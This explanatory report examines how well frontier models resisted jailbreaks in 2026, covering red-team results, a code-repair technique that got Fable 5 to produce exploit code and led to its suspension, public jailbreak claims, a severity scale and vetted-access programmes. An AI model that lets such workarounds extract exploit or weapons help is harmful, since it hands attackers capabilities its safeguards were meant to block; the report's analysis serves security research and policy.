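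Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They recommend that other developers screen requests, answers and the model's reasoning separately, and monitor its internal signals. If they are right about the cause, the gap between companies comes from differences in investment and could close.

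### What zero out of 1,000 means

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants doesn't show that none exists. If 0.3% of all variants worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time.

Timm and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, the 95% Wilson interval. When a test finds no successes in *n* attempts, the upper end of this interval is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

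Here *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence, so the upper end is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or about 0.38%. At that rate, a pool of 100 million variants would contain about 380,000 working jailbreaks. This is the worst case the data allow, not an estimate of the actual number. It is less plausible given that 500 expert-guided variants also failed, since such variants worked far more often than random ones on the weaker models.

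A more important limit is that the researchers fixed every attack in advance. They excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks cost too much to run at this scale, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The zeros are therefore evidence of how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol handle common attacks, but we can infer very little from them about how the models would handle a skilled attacker who can learn from failure.

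The test also used only chat messages, with no agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a wrong answer could count as a success if it was detailed and relevant.

### What expert attackers found

AISI's red team adapts to its targets, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But some systems were getting harder to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

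The 40-fold figure comes from only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and describes how much it varies. For one model, biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Across recent models from different companies, attack time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. This unevenness causes some of the public confusion about jailbreaks, because a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of offensive output from the same model.

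Greater capability doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attack. These scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training.

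OpenAI's results fit this explanation. When the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks without the surrounding safeguards, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5, so most of the improvement in the finished product must have come from the other layers. The company then worked on the model itself. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, reported in September 2026, Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in 12.

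Greater investment in safeguards hasn't yet stopped AISI from bypassing them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks with tools and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and acted against them before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

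### The resilience gap in open-weight models

A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, covers open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight of them, first plainly and then with known jailbreaks applied. The requests covered 11 hazards, from violent crime and weapons to defamation and privacy. The benchmark reports the difference as a "resilience gap":

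resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise was much larger for the three smaller models, at about 21 points, though three models are too few to draw much of a conclusion about the effect of model size.

A model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. For violent crime, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% (3 of 192) on plain requests to 16.67% under attack. All 11 hazards had unsafe shares between about 15% and 23% under attack, including those that models usually refused when asked plainly.

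Three of the large models had negative gaps: they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, which would be a sign of good safeguards. But the models may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the automated judge may have failed to understand some of the answers, and neither of these would be.

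The judge is a weak point in this benchmark. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second error rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because it would produce an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, about twice what the benchmark found under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so the error rate in the main results is unknown, and the benchmark's percentages are best read as rough comparisons. The gap was 19.8 points in the previous version, but the drop since then isn't evidence of progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

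### Why the results are compatible

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them in every round of testing before its launch. One reason is that FAR.AI tested the released version, after OpenAI had responded to the attacks that AISI reported. But the results could both be correct even for an identical system, because FAR.AI measured how often a fixed set of common attacks works, while AISI looked for at least one attack that works and could keep adjusting until it found one. Suppose that one variant in a million succeeds. A random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a successful one, but the full pool of 100 million would contain about 100, and an expert could use each failure to guide the search for one.

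The eight models in the MLCommons benchmark had to rely mainly on their training, whereas Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have classifiers and monitoring that the user can't remove. The benchmark also includes subjects such as defamation, which developers have made less effort to guard against than biological weapons. It counts individual unsafe answers, so a model can have a high unsafe rate even if it has no universal jailbreak.

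Safeguards also have to recognise which requests are harmful. A system that resists jailbreaks well can still do this badly, and users don't need a jailbreak to get answers to the harmful requests it misses. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on biology questions after its limited release. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In FAR.AI's baseline test, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with none of the 72 biology requests. The results probably differ because the two organisations chose different questions. FAR.AI selected requests with little or no legitimate use, which are the easiest to recognise as harmful.

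Even imperfect safeguards can be worth having. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. But attackers can switch models, so the length of that delay depends on the least protected model capable of the task. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's tools would have cost about $100 to $210 in every domain except biology.

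## What happened when one reported bypass took a model offline?

In June 2026, the US government treated one reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, and Anthropic shut the model off for every customer three days after its launch. Public accounts largely agree on what the model did but differ on whether it was dangerous and why the government reacted so strongly.

### From launch to shutdown

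Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model, Fable 5, that week. Its researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. This account comes from *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the unpublished report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing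 how to exploit a flaw.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to learn where a program is weak.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a scheduled call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

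Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply.

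The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. It strengthened calls abroad for countries to control their own AI. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes British and French politicians who saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on a few American companies.

### How the models came back

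Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the controls on Fable 5. In the letter, he credited Anthropic with "significant progress", but it wasn't clear how the company had answered the government's concerns.

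On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research.

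Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different approach to the same goal. An attacker who keeps trying the reported technique may also eventually get an answer, though Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help with an attack.

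Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for the exact technique, but right about the effect on defenders, because the new classifier wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging requests. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix justifies the extra false flags.

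Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

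Moussouris reached a similar conclusion. She says finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the everyday work of defence, and that a model that couldn't help with it would be of little use to defenders. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told *The Atlantic* that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The letter is good evidence of what defenders already do with AI, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatories could not assess the report directly.

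The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", whereas Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If Anthropic is right, a bypass of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, could matter more than the same bypass of a weaker model because it could give access to stronger capabilities.

Amazon's test can't show whether the technique would have unlocked those stronger abilities, because the researchers used flaws that they already knew about and that weaker models could find. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on code whose flaws other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability. That is true of the examples in the report, but it is harder to establish for every program an attacker might choose.

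Anthropic's defence is weakest on the exploit code. The company describes the whole episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Finding easy flaws fits that description, since Fable 5 blocks much of this work only as a precaution. But Anthropic's own rules put exploit development in the high-risk class that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The safeguard failed to block something it was supposed to block, even if an attacker could have got the same help from a cheaper model.

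Whether that justifies withdrawing a model depends on the standard. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. No developer can offer this. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies. A standard based on how much harm a bypass enables would avoid this problem, but in June Anthropic and the government had not agreed on one.

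### The legal grounds and the question of motive

The order cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

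Both were unusual grounds for this order. People who use Fable 5 over the internet don't receive its weights or code, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide on that basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

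In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

Critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused terms allowing its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on frontier models, said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A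 source familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

There is also evidence that the concern was real. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic also wasn't the only company affected. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request, after its model had already launched, with a warning of criminal penalties.

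Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which could explain the urgency. Semafor could not say what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Without that evidence, the best explanation is probably that the government was genuinely alarmed by the model's abilities and already distrusted the company.

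### The public jailbreak claims

Separately from Amazon's report, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X soon after the launch that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said were the model's standing instructions.

Anthropic disputed this. It said that the answers contained only general public information and that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. It also argued that Pliny had got the model past its conversational refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. A wider review of recent traffic found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions itself and doesn't treat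 their disclosure as a security failure.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that Fable 5's restriction on helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". They disagree partly about the word "jailbreak". Pliny may well have persuaded the model to continue when it should have refused. Many people would call that a jailbreak, but Anthropic reserves the word for meaningful help with something dangerous. Outsiders also can't check which model produced each answer, because Anthropic holds the logs.

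After the models returned in July, a different researcher, Vitto Rivabella, claimed a partial bypass. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported the claim as an online rumour, which is too little evidence to draw any conclusion about the new safeguards.

0DIN, which tests models against catalogues of known attacks, counted jailbreaks more systematically. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted its work on Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. The trend suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were improving, but the counts don't measure how much harm any of the jailbreaks could do.

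### A scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published the severity scale mentioned earlier, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The idea comes from conventional security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that companies can decide what to repair first.

The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four separate scores, which Anthropic calls axes:

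| Axis | Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
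| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The capability score measures hacking expertise, and the ease score measures skill with language models. An easy technique might produce only beginner-level help, while a very hard one might produce something that would impress an expert. Unreliable answers lower the capability score, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the ones that work.

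Someone scoring a jailbreak adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Anthropic may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be ready soon, but may not lower it. If the capability score is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

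By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would also score CJS-0, the lowest score on the scale, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That jailbreak led the government to restrict two models.

### Who scores, and against what?

In that comparison, Anthropic chose the rival models, ran the tests and reported the result. It may have done so fairly, but it had a strong interest in a low score. The rule against lowering a level doesn't solve this problem, because a company can give a low capability score at the start. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies being judged will have trouble winning trust. It would prefer a body with wider membership, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic is also represented among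 the founding members, so moving the work there would reduce the company's influence but not remove it.

The moving baseline is a harder problem. Suppose three companies sell models that can all write a working attack on a bank's software, which no earlier tool could do, and all three have equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one model provides no capability gain, because an attacker could use either of the others. All three jailbreaks therefore score CJS-0, even though together they give criminals an ability they didn't have before.

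The score is still useful for each company, because repairing one model's safeguards achieves little if attackers can move to another model. But a government needs to know what attackers can do with all the models combined, and three scores of zero would hide that. Scoring each jailbreak a second time, against the tools that existed before any of the three models came out, would reveal the problem. An outside body would need to choose the baseline date and keep the list of tools, or companies could dispute them whenever they disliked the result.

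A jailbreak's official severity also depends on whether a rival's model counts as available when someone has to jailbreak it first. In July, FAR.AI's tools could find a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for no more than about $210. If a model that cheap to jailbreak counts as available, one company's weak safeguards can lower the official severity of jailbreaks in other companies' models, at least for tasks that Grok can do. Open-weight models have a more lasting effect, because nobody can recall the copies. Once an open-weight model can do a task, jailbreaking a closed model to do it would score zero.

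The scale also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that could do far more damage in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Conventional security had a similar problem with CVSS. For years, US government agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers such facts.

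Anthropic still calls the published scale an early draft. It says it will begin adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. For less severe jailbreaks, a shared scale could at least have given Anthropic and the government more specific criteria to argue over during those 90 minutes in June.

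## Can the most capable models be kept to trusted users?

A severity scale helps a company respond after a safeguard fails. A developer can also reduce the risk in advance through limited release, in which the public gets a model with full safeguards and only vetted users get a version with fewer.

The public and restricted versions of a model often have much the same abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are a single underlying model, like their predecessors Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI trains separate cyber models, but mainly to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't intended to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is better at some specialised tasks but did worse than the public GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests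 of finding and reporting flaws. Vetting therefore mostly controls who may use abilities that the public model also has, and it doesn't protect against someone who jailbreaks the public model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the best-known limited release on April 7, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it didn't plan to release to the public, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the purpose as defensive, with partners using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

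The company restricted Mythos Preview because, in a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

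By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack on their software would do the most damage. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

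In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it launched Fable 5 with the classifiers described earlier. Members of Project Glasswing moved to Mythos 5, and in October Anthropic transferred them to the top tier of a much larger vetting programme.

### Who can get access now

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. The table shows the main differences as of December 2026.

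| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, secure logins |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | As above, plus proof of professional testing work, background checks, and controls on devices and networks |
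| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | As above, plus a detailed review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Most defensive work, using general models that refuse less | Identity or business checks; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, using specialised cyber models | Separate approval, with stronger verification and access controls |

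A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and evidence of recent client work. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every tier. It normally keeps all programme members' traffic to look for misuse, and it doesn't loosen the biology safeguards for any of them.

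OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much the company's access tiers change what a model will do. OpenAI tested advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the external filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. When Red customers use that model, OpenAI depends much more on having admitted the right customers and on monitoring what they do.

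Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest cyber model, which launched in November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number had access at first because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

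The two companies have partly swapped positions since April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was then shifting from limiting models to verifying users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic's programme had about 50 members at the time. Now individual bug-bounty hunters can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for defensive work if they have a passport and a paid plan. OpenAI doesn't take individual applications for its cyber models, and its customers with only Blue access get the standard safeguards on its newest general models.

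### What an identity check can establish

In May, OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. An identity check mainly establishes who the user is when they apply for access.

Vetting customers can't establish what they will do with the model later. A passport and a live photograph can show that a real person applied, a business registration shows that a company exists, and a certificate shows that a tester passed an exam. A thief might also take over an approved account, which is why both companies have strict login rules. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

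When an organisation applies, Anthropic checks the business and the person applying. The organisation then chooses the other users and, in the upper tiers, attests that it runs background checks. Even then, Anthropic might not know each user's nationality, the issue that led it to shut down Fable 5 in June.

The companies depend largely on customers' promises about targets and permission. For example, Anthropic asks an in-house red team to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is stronger than the "I'm allowed to do this" that worked so often in Talos's logs, because a named company makes the claim and can lose access if it is false. That should deter a firm that depends on its reputation, but would do less to deter a criminal with a false identity who needs the account for only one attack.

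An honest applicant can also pose risks that a passport check can't rule out. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel a customer to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologised. Its notice doesn't explain the fault or give the number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

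### How outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview

On April 21, two weeks after Project Glasswing began, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since launch day.

Anthropic confirmed very little of this. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, but did not say that the access had happened. On April 22, it added that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

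The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting. The group communicated through a private Discord channel, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It combined the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic, with information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Bloomberg report. Members had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

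The claim that they did no harm presumably comes from the group itself, and outsiders would need the logs to check it. Anthropic also did not say in its April statements how many people used the model or when their access ended. Six weeks later, it roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in Project Glasswing and said that each new one would have to meet its security requirements before getting access.

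If Bloomberg's account is right, the group didn't need a jailbreak. Checks on Apple or Microsoft would not have stopped it, because it got in through a company that worked for Anthropic. The two weeks of use suggest that monitoring either failed to detect the group or didn't lead to a block in time. That is a serious weakness in a limited release, where there are few legitimate users and an unfamiliar one should be easier to notice.

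### Why every addition widens the boundary

Each new partner brings employees, contractors, devices and suppliers, any of which could let an outsider in. This risk grows with the number of partners, following the same formula as for repeated attempts. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider reach the model. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

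The 1% figure is only an illustration, and real organisations' risks aren't independent. Many use the same cloud services and contractors, so a fault in one of these could expose several organisations at once. Better security can reduce each organisation's risk, but if the number of organisations rises from 50 to 200, that risk has to fall to about a quarter of its old value just to keep the overall risk the same.

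Approved customers can reach Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly, and Anthropic needs its monitoring to work on each route. By default, Anthropic requires human review of automated safety alerts, which Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support. For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations already exempt from its data-retention rules. Access can also extend beyond security staff, because approval on Team, one of Anthropic's business plans, applies to every user in the organisation.

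Anthropic partly avoids this problem by sharing the model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can prompt a model directly. A security company could build a tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a list of suggested repairs, so its customers couldn't ask for an exploit. Anthropic now accepts applications for some products of this kind, but not yet for products whose users can prompt the model.

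OpenAI also has a partner programme that lets vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in their products, although it bans ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling or sharing their access, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

These arrangements can help thousands of customers while far fewer people prompt the model. Some risk remains because a repair reveals where the flaw was, as the dispute over Amazon's test showed. Each vendor is also another company that an intruder could attack to reach the model.

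### Copying through ordinary accounts

Even perfect vetting would not stop distillation, because a rival can collect the public models' answers through ordinary accounts. If the rival spreads the work over many accounts, closing a few won't stop the collection.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

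Both sides are partly right. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so the dispute is mostly about permission and scale.

It is harder to say how much the copying has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling the question would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been without the copied answers, which no outsider can observe.

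Filters can limit which skills a rival copies, as they did for the Chinese lab that gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable 5. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A rival might therefore gain some of that ability by copying answers to ordinary programming questions, which the cyber classifier should allow. Fable 5 also has a classifier for distillation, but distillation is hard to detect because a single programming question from a copier can look exactly like one from a customer.

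### When an open-weight model catches up

Other developers may also reach the same level through their own research. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Once one of these companies publishes the weights of such a model, vetting Mythos customers will no longer keep that level of ability away from criminals.

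Anthropic's forecast is plausible, although the company has an interest in making the need for defence sound urgent and the forecast concerns models in general, not specifically open-weight ones. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only months, and the leading companies are moving quickly. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

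A restricted ability can quickly spread to a company's other products, as Anthropic's own results show. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5 to the public with its safeguards on, so it already relies on classifiers as well as vetting to restrict that level of ability.

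Defenders may still have an advantage when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, because they will have newer and stronger models by then. This will help organisations that have used those models to repair their systems, but not a hospital still running unpatched software.

### Does the delay help defenders?

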